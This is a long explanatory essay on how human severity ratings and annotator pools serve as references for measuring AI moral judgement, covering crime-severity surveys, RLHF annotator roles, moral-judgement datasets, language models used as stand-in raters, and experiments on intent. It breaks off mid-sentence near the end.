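# Whose moral judgement to measure AI against: severity ratings, annotator pools and the limits of universal norms

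## What severity ratings are and what can be claimed from them

A severity rating is a person's judgement, on a scale, of how wrong, harmful or serious something is. The item rated may be a crime, a social-media post, a one-line story about someone misbehaving, or a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request. Researchers who want to test an AI system's moral judgement usually collect ratings from people first, then have the system rate the same items and compare the results. The human ratings are the reference ratings, and their quality limits how good the test can be.

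To produce severity ratings, researchers pay or ask people, called annotators or raters, to judge a set of items by answering a fixed question on a scale. The people who answer form the annotator pool. The target population is the larger group whose judgement the researchers want to measure, such as the adults of a country or the users of a platform. The pool can differ a good deal from this population because it often consists of whoever signed up for the work.

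### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has three posts. In the first, a man threatens to beat up a named neighbour. In the second, a woman shares a nude photograph of herself without a warning. In the third, someone offers tickets to a concert that does not exist. Five annotators from an online work site answer the question "How serious is it that someone posted this?" for each post, on a scale from 0 (not at all serious) to 4 (extremely serious). A rating scale with a few ordered options like this is called a Likert scale.

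| Post | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Nude photograph | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Fake tickets | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of annotators. It is a fair summary of the ticket ratings, since everyone gave a 2 or a 3. It doesn't describe anyone's view of the photograph very well, because three people see little or nothing wrong and two see something seriously wrong.

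The posts also belong to three content categories (violence, sexual content and fraud), which are classes of items that researchers treat together. The researcher could change one detail, so that a former boyfriend posts the photograph without the woman's consent. If the ratings rise sharply, the researcher has learned something about the annotators' judgement structure, meaning which features of an item (intent, damage, consent, the victim) raise or lower its rating, and by how much.

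Next she has a language model rate the posts several times, and its averages are 2.8, 0.6 and 1.4. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how far two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and here it is a perfect 1. Agreement is whether the ratings are the same, and here the model is a full point lower every time. Another model might give 3.5, 2.2 and 1.9. It is only about half a point off on average, but it puts the photograph above the tickets, and its correlation drops to 0.86. Which model is better depends on whether the researcher needs the order of the posts or the level of the ratings. The constant gap in the first model's ratings may not reflect leniency, because people and models have scale habits, a tendency to use certain parts of a scale whatever the item.

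The five annotators nearly agree about the threat but disagree widely about the photograph. No model can match all five ratings of the photograph, so the best agreement a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, depends on how much the annotators agree with each other.

### Where such ratings enter AI work

Human judgements first enter during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of making a language model more helpful and less harmful, annotators rank the model's outputs. A reward model then learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs with a high predicted score (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

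Developers can also use severity levels to train the filters that screen a chatbot's answers. *BingoGuard* (2025) describes a filter, trained on 54,897 examples, that learns to predict both whether an answer is harmful and how severe the harm is. Its severity levels follow written rubrics, one for each of 11 harmful topics, so they reflect a set of rules rather than polled opinion. Human annotators differ in the same way, since crowd raters give their own views while trained raters apply written guidelines.

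Safety testing relies on ratings too. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), native English speakers in the United States rated the harmfulness of 2,904 model responses, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), in each of two phases. Seventeen annotators produced 47,408 annotations in the first phase, and 12 produced 34,848 in the second. With so few annotators, the ratings are much better evidence of what those people think than of what Americans in general think.

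Scales differ between projects. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's study of training models to give safe answers instead of flat refusals, reviewers scored answers from 0 for unsafe to 3 for safe. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters scored each image twice on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

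Other papers test moral judgement directly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses one-sentence scenes that members of a national online panel had rated for wrongness on a five-point scale. They gave 3.7 to a professor who marks a student down out of dislike, and 2.8 to an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of similar scenes with average human ratings. The models' ratings followed roughly the same order as the human ones but differed in level. On average the models were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and milder about disloyalty, defiance of authority and violations of purity.

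*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations of .91 to .98 between human moral ratings and those of three fairly small models. But when the same models rated sentences for grammar, their ratings also correlated with how moral the content was (at about .4), which is a reason not to read too much into the first result. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worry more generally in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly measure whether models match human judgements and may miss the moral reasoning that real use requires.

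### The precedent: measuring the seriousness of crimes

Severity ratings are much older than AI. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone had 266 Chicago students underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. He then converted the proportions choosing each offence into distances on a scale. If 90 per cent of people think A worse than B, and only 55 per cent think B worse than C, then A must lie further from B than B does from C. All four sex offences on his list ranked as more serious than every property offence. Thurstone described what he had measured as seriousness "as judged", and allowed that the students' order might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

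In the early 1960s, American crime statistics gave every counted offence the same weight, so a hundred extra pickpocketings moved the crime rate as much as a hundred extra murders. To address this, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang derived weights from the judgements of university students, juvenile court judges and Philadelphia police officers, which they published in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) reports the results of a 1977 national survey for 204 short descriptions of crimes.

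In the survey, 60,000 adults from a nationally representative sample of households each rated 25 crimes. Interviewers told them that stealing a bicycle from the street scored 10 and that a crime twice as serious should score 20. The researchers then put all the answers on a common scale, which ran from 0.2 for a child who plays truant to 72.1 for a bomb in a public building that kills 20 people. Scores varied greatly with the details of the crime. A man who stabs his wife to death scored 39.2, a woman who stabs her husband to death 27.9, and a parent who beats a young child to death 47.8. Not every difference is meaningful. A bomb that injured one person scored higher than a bomb that injured 20 (33.0 against 30.5), perhaps because no one saw the whole list and many people rated one of these items without seeing the other.

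Groups also agreed more on the order of offences than on how serious each one was. Wolfgang and colleagues recount a 1975 study by Figlio in which students, juvenile detainees and adult prisoners ranked offences in the same order but agreed little on how much harm each one did. When Marlene Hsu repeated the Sellin and Wolfgang exercise in Taiwan in 1973, the men's ratings correlated at .95 with the Philadelphia ones, but the slope of the line relating the two was .60, where identical ratings would have given 1. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would have missed this difference.

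Severity ratings appeal to online platforms because they could help moderators deal with the worst content first. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) hoped that *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* would serve this purpose. They interviewed 52 people, of whom 40 were experts in fields such as moderation policy and mental health and 12 were ordinary social-media users, and had them sort cards describing harms. From this they identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity, including intent, scale and the vulnerability of the victim.

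### Three claims from the same numbers

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which published the 1977 survey, suggested that a measure of this kind could show whether sentences were appropriate. But the scores record what American adults thought. They can show that a sentence was too light only if those adults were right, or if judges ought to follow their views whether or not they were right.

Someone can claim that a set of ratings predicts what a named population would say, is evidence of what is right, or carries authority because these people are entitled to decide. The example of the five annotators and their three posts can show how the defence of each claim would differ.

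When a researcher uses the ratings for prediction, they serve as a proxy for the judgement of the whole population, which she can't measure directly. She has to show that her pool resembles that population, and five recruits from a work site aren't enough. If someone with Ann's views had taken Carla's place, the mean for the photograph would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.8. A larger random sample would reduce this problem, and she can check the result by asking new people. The split over the photograph doesn't count against the ratings, because a good prediction has to show any split in the population, which the mean alone doesn't do. To predict what people in another country would answer, she also needs data from there, because whether ratings transfer from one population to another is a separate empirical question.

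Now suppose she claims that selling fake tickets really is worse than posting the photograph. She is then proposing a moral norm about what *is* wrong, rather than reporting what people think is wrong, and even a perfect sample of the population would not be enough to support it. She also needs some reason to think that the annotators are good judges of right and wrong.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, shows that adding people makes the majority more reliable only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, and a bigger group does *worse*. A table of ratings doesn't show which case applies.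 In the 1977 survey, two people willingly engaging in a homosexual act scored 1.3, above being drunk in public at 0.8. Those scores are good evidence of American opinion at the time, but many readers today will think that opinion was mistaken.

Claiming that ratings have the authority to settle a decision is different again. Suppose a platform promises to leave up any post with a mean rating below 2, and the photograph stays up as a result. Nobody has to believe that the annotators judged it correctly, just as the losing side in an election need not believe that the winners were right. But the platform does have to explain why these people get to settle the matter. Random selection from everyone the decision affects might be a reason. Five strangers on a crowdwork site have no such standing, and they were asked how serious the post was, not whether to remove it.

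Coyne draws nearly the same distinctions in his account of what annotators contribute to RLHF. He separates evidence from authority, and evidence about facts from evidence about a community's beliefs and preferences. A prediction of what a named population would say is evidence about a community. He also describes a role that the three claims leave out, called extension, in which annotators stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said openly in 2022 that it was aligning its model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If annotators had this role and the platform's rulebook put nudity at 3, Eva would be right about the photograph and the other four would need retraining.

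Coyne's main point is that these roles call for different procedures. When annotators extend a designer's own judgement, the designer may pick like-minded people, test them against his own answers and treat dissent as noise, all of which would invalidate a poll. When annotators represent a community, Coyne advises against using agreement as a check on quality, because there is no reason to expect a varied public to agree. He would also keep the percentages rather than reduce them to a majority verdict. When annotators supply evidence about facts, agreement is a better sign of quality, and expertise matters more than representativeness. For annotators to have authority, they must be a random and representative group, and the developer must agree to be bound by their judgement.

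Some of the roles can be combined. Coyne gives the example of juries, borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund. We have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get at the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Extension and authority conflict, because a panel isn't independent if the company removes members who disagree with it. A company that filters its annotators this way and then advertises the result as the public's judgement appears to hand over responsibility while keeping it.

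The annotators themselves may not know which role they are in. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that a labeller could do this by applying company policy, her own standards or those of the community. Ann's 0 for the photograph may likewise be her own opinion and Eva's 3 a guess at what most people would think, in which case their mean averages answers to two different questions. The raters in *Whose View of Safety?* answered those two questions separately.

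## Choosing whose judgement the ratings represent

A researcher collecting severity ratings must first decide whose judgement to measure. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides this decision into three: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum was writing about proposals for AI systems to take their ethics from society rather than from their designers. He objects that society has no single ethical view, so the result depends on these three choices, as it does for any set of severity ratings.

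Baum's main example is a self-driving car that has to choose its speed. Driving fast saves the occupants time, but it uses more energy and so harms nearly everyone else. If the car learns from the settings its occupants choose, only the occupants have standing. Measuring a person's views is also hard. Suppose the owner is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will go fast, while a car that asks her how she *ought* to drive will slow down. Baum thinks either method has some claim to capturing her true view.

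For aggregation, he uses an old voting puzzle. Three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. A researcher who averages ratings avoids this cycle, because means always have an order, but she has to assume that one person's 3 is equivalent to another's. That is doubtful, because people use rating scales differently. She also still has to choose a decision rule. The nude photograph in the invented example stayed up under a cut-off at a mean of 2. A platform that removes anything two people in five rate at 3 or higher would take it down, since Carla gave it a 4 and Eva a 3.

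Baum argues that designers can't leave all this to the AI system, because any procedure for deciding who gets a say has to start with some people who already have one. American women, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum later warned, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, that people who want a particular result can manipulate all three choices.

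### The candidates

A system's users are the most natural group for a developer to ask. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users' preferences. They limit the argument to subjective tasks. If raters disagree about how many times a name occurs in a document, at least one of them has made a mistake. But their judgement of whether a sentence is sexist depends on their own experiences and beliefs, so it matters who the raters are.

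In Kraus and Kroll's case study, an American technology company was choosing between two filters meant to stop controversial questions from reaching a workplace assistant. On a set of 7,795 questions, the stricter filter flagged 988 that the other let through, and let through only 23 that the other flagged. Kraus and Kroll showed 50 of the questions that only the stricter filter had flagged to 80 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid survey participants. To match what they knew of the product's users, they chose fluent English speakers with a degree who lived in one of six English-speaking countries. The participants mostly said that the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter filter suited the users better.

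This is a good model of how to choose a pool, but the participants' answers don't fully support the conclusion. They said what kind of question each one was, but nobody asked them whether the assistant should refuse to answer it, and many people want help with questions that have no factual answer. Kraus and Kroll also admit that the method works best when the developer knows who the users are, and that crowdwork sites don't represent whole countries.

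Asking only users also raises a moral objection, because the people who get hurt may not be users. A man may post a nude photograph of his former girlfriend, without her consent, on a platform she doesn't use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, which in Baum's terms gave them standing. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) recall in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that Tay learned to deny the Holocaust and that Microsoft withdrew it within hours.

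Asking the people whom the system's outputs affect answers this objection, and it fits the ordinary idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. They may also notice things that others miss. *Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research which found that annotators were more sensitive to toxic comments about their own minority group. But it is difficult to find and ask everyone affected. Young children, animals and people not yet born can't answer at all. For them, Baum suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone who is available tries to say what the absent party would want. Other groups can answer but are small, so a pool may include only a handful of their members.

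A national public is much easier to define. Researchers can check their sample against a census, and the choice is easy to defend when a decision binds the whole country. The 1977 American crime survey used this population. But a national mean can hide the view of the group that an item concerns, and one country's public doesn't represent the users of a chatbot available in a hundred countries.

Experts are the better choice when a rating depends on facts that most people don't know. An online fraud investigator, for example, knows which scams tend to empty a victim's bank account, which a layperson may not. It's less clear what expertise in ethics adds. *EALM* (2023) used annotators who had taken ethics courses and were native English speakers to build MP-ETHICS, a dataset of ethical judgements, and acknowledges that their collective biases may have affected the data. Baum doubts that careful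 reflection reliably improves people's moral views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which would mean the end of humanity. Baum leaves open how typical Benatar is of philosophers.

Trained raters give more consistent answers, which is what a company wants when checking whether a model follows the company's rules. But training can replace the judgement the researcher meant to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

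The remaining option is a convenience crowd, meaning whoever signs up for the task on a site such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. A crowd is quick and cheap to recruit, and it's often good enough for a first look at whether a detail such as intent raises a rating, but it doesn't represent any particular population. Most well-known datasets of moral judgement come from crowds.

### Who rated the well-known datasets

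Five datasets recur in research on AI and moral judgement. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected short rules about everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The ETHICS benchmark, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), uses brief scenarios to test a model's grasp of basic moral ideas. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used the Commonsense Norm Bank, which pools several older datasets, to train Delphi, a model that judges the morality of whatever situation a user types in. DICES, from *DICES Dataset* (2023), records how safe a varied group of people found a chatbot's replies. PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains feedback on language models from people in many countries.

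| Dataset | Material | Raters | Where they lived | Recruitment | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 292,000 rules of thumb | 137 | United States (94% for ten years or more) | Mechanical Turk, with a paid qualifying test | Gender, race, age, class, education and more, but not in the public files |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 scenarios | Not reported | United States, Canada, United Kingdom | Mechanical Turk | Not reported |
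| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgements | No total reported | Not reported for the whole | Taken over from the crowdworkers of older datasets | Not reported for the whole |
| DICES | 1,340 chatbot conversations | 252 | United States and India | Paid contractors, chosen to balance certain groups | Gender, race, age, education (44 gave no race) |
| PRISM | Feedback on language models | 1,500 | 38 countries | Census-based samples in the UK and US, a wide spread elsewhere | Countries of birth and residence, among other things |

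The countries listed for ETHICS come from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). An appendix to the original ETHICS paper mentions only labels "from the US". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi, cites ETHICS as a case where nothing is known about the annotators except that they worked on Mechanical Turk. The figures listed for DICES come from a paper by Homan and colleagues that doesn't use the name DICES. The data appear to be the same, though, and the same eight researchers wrote both that paper and the DICES one.

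PRISM has by far the widest reach of the five, but it is not a representative sample of the world. Its census-based samples give the UK and the US extra weight, and in most regions outside Europe one or two countries supply most of the participants. An average for Africa, for instance, may mostly reflect South Africa. Going back to the same people can also narrow a pool. *PRISM-X* (2026) re-recruited 530 of the original 1,500 participants, and 47 per cent of those lived in the UK or the US.

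The lack of information about the Norm Bank's annotators drew criticism early on. The Norm Bank's creators had called their project diverse, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that this could mean diverse moral views, diverse backgrounds or merely a wide range of examples. The critics found no evidence that the crowdworkers differed in age, gender or culture. They added that demographic figures wouldn't have shown whether the workers' moral views were diverse, since people of different ages and races can hold the same views.

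Researchers can ask raters about their moral views. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a collection of moral judgements on chatbot replies, 186 trained Mechanical Turk workers reported their politics and filled in a moral questionnaire. The liberal-leaning workers put more emphasis on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, while the conservative-leaning workers valued all five more evenly. A quarter of the workers leaned conservative, and they wrote 22 per cent of the annotations. The gap is small here, but when people can do as many tasks as they like, a few busy workers can dominate a dataset even if the pool of raters looks balanced.

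### How a pool drops out of sight

Social Chemistry 101 is unusually well documented. Forbes and colleagues report that 89 per cent of their 137 workers were white, and they limit the study to English-speaking cultures in North America. The workers completed 365,000 structured annotations, an average of about 2,700 each. But the public files leave out the annotators' demographics, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses demographics that the dataset's creators supplied on request. The Norm Bank includes the judgements "as is", mixed with others. Someone who downloads it can see very little about who made the very large number of judgements it contains.

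In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (September 2026), Li, Teng and colleagues build a "graded human moral reference" from 251,334 records in Social Chemistry and use it to train models to resist disguised harmful requests. Each record scores an action on how bad or good it is, from −2 to 2, and on agreement, from 0 to 4. They divide the size of each score by its maximum and multiply the results to get a strength. An action rated very bad (−2) with the highest agreement (4) gets 1 × 1 = 1, and an action rated bad (−1) with an agreement of 3 gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. They interpret a strength near 1 as marking an action that annotators "both judged extreme and agreed upon".

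The annotators can't have agreed with each other, because Li and colleagues kept only entries that a single worker had judged. The agreement score is that worker's guess at how many people would share the judgement. The other score may not reflect the worker's own opinion, because Forbes and colleagues told workers to record the judgement in the rule, which somebody else had usually written, and to show any disagreement through the agreement score. A strength of 1 means that one person read a harsh rule and thought nearly everyone would accept it.

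The guesses also vary with the annotator's background. Forbes and colleagues collected answers from 50 workers for each of 400 of the rules, and women, city dwellers and more educated workers tended to expect slightly more agreement than others did. Those 400 rules are the obvious ones to use for measuring real agreement between annotators, but the restriction to single-worker entries removes them.

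This doesn't necessarily undermine Li and colleagues' main result, since training on these records may make models safer whatever the records measure. They also acknowledge that their reference is not an exact description of human moral thinking, and that moral categories can vary between cultures. But the word "human" is a problem, because readers of the 2026 paper have to go back to an appendix from 2020 to find out which humans it refers to.

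### When the mix of raters decides the label

The make-up of a rater pool matters most when groups disagree. Homan and colleagues open their paper with a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged the conversation unsafe, 35 judged it safe and 8 were unsure. Only 36 per cent of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

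Suppose that only these two groups had rated the conversation, and let *b* be the share of Black raters in the pool. The share of all raters who say "unsafe" is then

0.70*b* + 0.36(1 − *b*) = 0.36 + 0.34*b*.

With 10 per cent Black raters, 39 per cent of the pool would say "unsafe". With equal numbers from each group, 53 per cent would. "Unsafe" becomes the majority label once Black raters make up more than about 41 per cent of the pool. Whoever recruits the raters can therefore determine the label, perhaps without knowing it, even if no rater changes their mind.

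The example shows how the arithmetic works, but each group had so few raters that a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 34-point gap runs from roughly 7 to 60 points. The true figure among White raters might even be above half, in which case no mix of the two groups would change the label. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't evidence of how large such gaps usually are.

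The percentages also depend on the rule for combining answers. Each rater answered a long list of questions about different kinds of harm, and a single "unsafe" answer made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A stricter rule, such as requiring two "unsafe" answers, could have lowered the percentages but not raised them.

The researcher's pool does not have to match the population. For this part of the data, Homan and colleagues deliberately recruited a balance of races, ages and genders, which is why there were nearly as many Black raters as White ones. A pool in proportion to the American public would have had far fewer Black raters, and their view would have been much harder to measure. However, the raw majority of a balanced pool represents no actual population. To estimate the national view, the researcher has to multiply each group's result by that group's share of the public and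 add up the products. She can do the same for the users of a particular product if she knows the share of each group among them. She can reweight the results this way only if the dataset keeps each group's answers separate, as DICES does, instead of storing only the majority label.

### Whether a group's own ratings predict it best

Agis Lerner and colleagues tested whether a model meant to predict a group's judgements should learn from that group. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of often toxic comments that differed mainly in the group they mentioned, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. The workers gave their own opinion and also guessed what the average American would say. The researchers then added an older set of annotations, trained separate classifiers on the answers of different groups, and tested each classifier on every group.

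Training a classifier on a group's answers usually made it no better at predicting that group than training it on the opposite group. Classifiers trained on White annotators predicted non-White annotators' answers better (58.4 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50) than those trained on non-White annotators (55.6). For annotators aged 38 and over, training on younger people worked better than training on their own age group (62.9 against 59.1). But for White annotators and people under 38, training on their own group did work better.

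People's own opinions differed by age, politics and education. But the classifiers learned only people's guesses about the average American's opinion, because the older annotations contained few personal opinions. Such guesses can differ a good deal from a person's own view. Compared with younger annotators, for example, those aged 38 and over leaned one way in their own opinions and the other way in their guesses. Agis Lerner and colleagues aren't sure why some groups were easier to predict, but they suggest that the amount of data and the disagreement within each group may partly explain it.

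The result undermines the assumption that hiring members of a group is enough to make a model reflect that group. It also strengthens the case for including group members' answers in the *test* data. Agis Lerner and colleagues could find that training on White annotators' answers worked better for non-White annotators only because they had non-White annotators' answers to check against.

The researchers also had classifiers trained on different groups vote, with equal weight for each classifier. An ordinary classifier trained on all the answers gives each answer the same weight, so the groups that supplied the most answers have the most influence. The researchers compared the two methods on 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, the smallest of which contained only five annotators. The vote did significantly better for nine combinations and significantly worse for none.

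### Language models as stand-in annotators

Recruiting people from many groups takes time and money. A researcher can instead describe a person to a language model, for example a female student of Asian ethnicity aged between 18 and 25, and have it rate an item as that person would. In Baum's terms, this is measurement by proxy. But proxies are usually used because the party concerned can't answer, and a researcher could ask such students directly.

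Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, built a test of this kind from DICES. They sorted the DICES prompts into 14 areas of safety, used a model to write more prompts for the areas that had few, and attached a demographic profile to each prompt. Three language models then judged how safe each prompt was, given its profile. The best, GPT-4o, achieved a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and a "demographic sensitivity" of only 0.12. Naseem and colleagues say these figures confirm that such testing can be both scalable and "demographically robust".

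Low sensitivity is a worrying sign in a stand-in annotator. Researchers give the model a group's profile to find out how that group's judgement differs, and they can't learn this from a model that gives much the same answer whatever the profile. Real groups sometimes differ a great deal, as they did over the lynching tree. Perhaps they wouldn't have differed on the prompts in this test, but only real people's ratings of the same prompts could show that. Naseem and colleagues deliberately did without human annotators because they wanted to remove human subjectivity. High reliability can't replace those ratings, since a model can be consistently wrong about a group.

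The set-up also hides disagreement *within* groups. The models ran with randomness switched off, so the same prompt with the same profile should always get the same answer. Of the 23 Black raters who judged the lynching tree conversation, about 16 called it unsafe and about 7 did not, whereas 23 simulated raters with identical profiles would all have agreed. When a model does respond to a profile, it may be responding to a stereotype. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model was asked to write a safety-related question reflecting the worldview of a female college student from an urban Asian background, and it wrote one about social media and sustainable fashion.

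The three models were already old in 2026, and newer ones may play their assigned roles better. Demographic information can help a model that has learned from real answers. Agis Lerner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which details about the annotators greatly improved a hate speech classifier's predictions of each annotator's ratings. But that classifier was trained on human ratings, and its predictions could be checked against human ratings.

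At present, a language model cannot replace annotators from the group. It can help a researcher test her instructions or find items that might divide people and should therefore get more human raters. To use it for more than this, she needs to collect ratings from members of the group on a sample of the same items, keep them hidden from the model, and check whether the model reproduces the group's average rating, its difference from other groups, and the amount of disagreement among its members. A good match on threats of violence would not show that the model also matches the group on nudity or fraud.

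## Sorting content into categories that people judge differently

After choosing an annotator pool, a researcher has to decide which items to group together. People can give two items the same severity rating for different reasons, and a detail that makes one item much worse may hardly affect the other. The simplest method, comparing average ratings on a single severity scale, hides these differences, so it is a poor guide to how people would judge a new item that differs from the old ones in some detail.

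A simple model of judgement structure makes the problem easier to see. Each category has a base level, and each feature of an item raises or lowers the rating from there:

rating = base level for the category + (weight of intent in that category × intent) + (weight of damage in that category × damage) + …

Each feature is 1 if the item has it and 0 if it doesn't, and its weight is the number of points it adds. Two categories have the same judgement structure if their weights are the same, even if one has a higher base level.

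### An invented example

Suppose annotators in a community that forbids pork rate injuries and breaches of the taboo from 0 to 4. The items vary in whether the person acted deliberately and whether someone was hospitalised (bad pork can cause food poisoning). For injuries, the base level is 0.6, intent adds 2.2 and a hospital stay adds 1.0. For the taboo, the base level is 2.0, and intent and a hospital stay add only 0.2 each.

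| | Injury | Food taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, nobody in hospital | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Accident, someone in hospital | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deliberate, nobody in hospital | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Deliberate, someone in hospital | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The two categories have the same mean severity rating. But people rate an injury 2.2 points lower if it was an accident, and eating pork only 0.2 points lower if it was a mistake. If the researcher ignores the categories and fits one set of weights to all eight items, she gets a base level of 1.3, plus 1.2 for intent and 0.6 for a hospital stay. These weights fit neither category well. They predict 1.3 both for an accidental knock that sends nobody to hospital, which people rated 0.6, and for eating pork by mistake without falling ill, which people rated 2.0.

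Real judgements aren't always simple sums. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from the 1970s in which people judged someone who had done both good and bad things. The worst deed counted most, and good deeds only partly made up for it. Zhang and colleagues then had ten language models choose the morally better of two people, and used the choices to score single acts and pairs of acts. Adding the scores of the two acts explained 73 per cent of the variation in how the models judged the pairs of acts. But every model gave extra credit for one extreme virtue, even alongside a minor wrong. These studies combine several acts rather than several features of one act, but they suggest treating the formula as a first approximation.

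### Moral rules and conventions

Psychologists have long argued about whether people judge different kinds of wrong differently. Elliot Turiel's *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) separates moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as wearing a school uniform. Turiel asked children whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it or if another country had no rule against it. They typically said that hitting would still be wrong but that leaving off the uniform would be fine. In terms of the formula, an authority's permission greatly lowers the rating of an unconventional act but barely lowers the rating of an immoral one.

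The division may not be this clean. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn moral wrongs less if the wrongs had happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accepted them.

In 1993 Haidt, Koller and Dias asked 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Brazil and the United States about acts that offend people but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities treated the acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most of the other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgements better than any harm they saw in the acts. A researcher therefore can't sort items into moral and conventional ones just by reading them, because the answer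 depends on who is asked.

### How much intent counts

Intent is useful for comparing categories because a writer can change it without changing what happens. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) had 241 people on Mechanical Turk each rate one act from 1 (not at all morally wrong) to 7 (very morally wrong). The act was a harm (such as poisoning a colleague), incest, or consuming something taboo (a pet dog or urine), done either knowingly or by accident. Ratings for harm fell by 4.63 points, from 6.68 when deliberate to 2.05 when accidental. Ratings for incest fell by only 1.79 points, from 6.03 to 4.24, and those for taboo food and drink by 1.01, from 6.29 to 5.28.

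A later experiment in the same paper varied intent and outcome separately, using a story about a food allergy and one about sleeping with a sibling. In the version where incest is intended but doesn't occur, someone sleeps with a person they wrongly believe to be their sibling.

| | Harm | Incest |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent intent, nothing bad happens | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| Accident | 3.16 | 4.40 |
| Failed attempt | 6.00 | 4.20 |
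| Deliberate and completed | 6.50 | 6.40 |

Fitting the formula to these means gives harm weights of 3.4 for intent and 0.6 for outcome, and incest weights of 1.7 and 1.9. With these weights, the formula comes within 0.2 points of all eight means, but the weights are rough because the groups averaged only about 22 people.

"Outcome" doesn't quite capture what people minded about incest, either. They rated an attempt with a real sibling that was interrupted by a fire alarm at 5.65, well above the 4.20 for sleeping with a supposed sibling who turned out to be unrelated. No incest took place in either case, but the interrupted attempt came closer. The same change made almost no difference to ratings of harm (5.85 and 6.00).

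Other researchers have successfully repeated four of the experiments in Young and Saxe's *When ignorance is no excuse* using the same stories, according to FORRT's public record of replications. But repeating an experiment with the same stories can't show whether the stories were a fair comparison.

Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020), in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, argue that the stories weren't closely matched. In the dog story, your partner freezes the meat of your dead pet and you later eat it. In the accidental version you think it is beef, but people may still be condemning your partner for freezing the dog. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur wrote 14 pairs of stories that matched more closely. In one pair, a man is baking a birthday cake, and the flour contains weevils in the disgusting version and bits of glass in the harmful one. He either notices them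 or doesn't.

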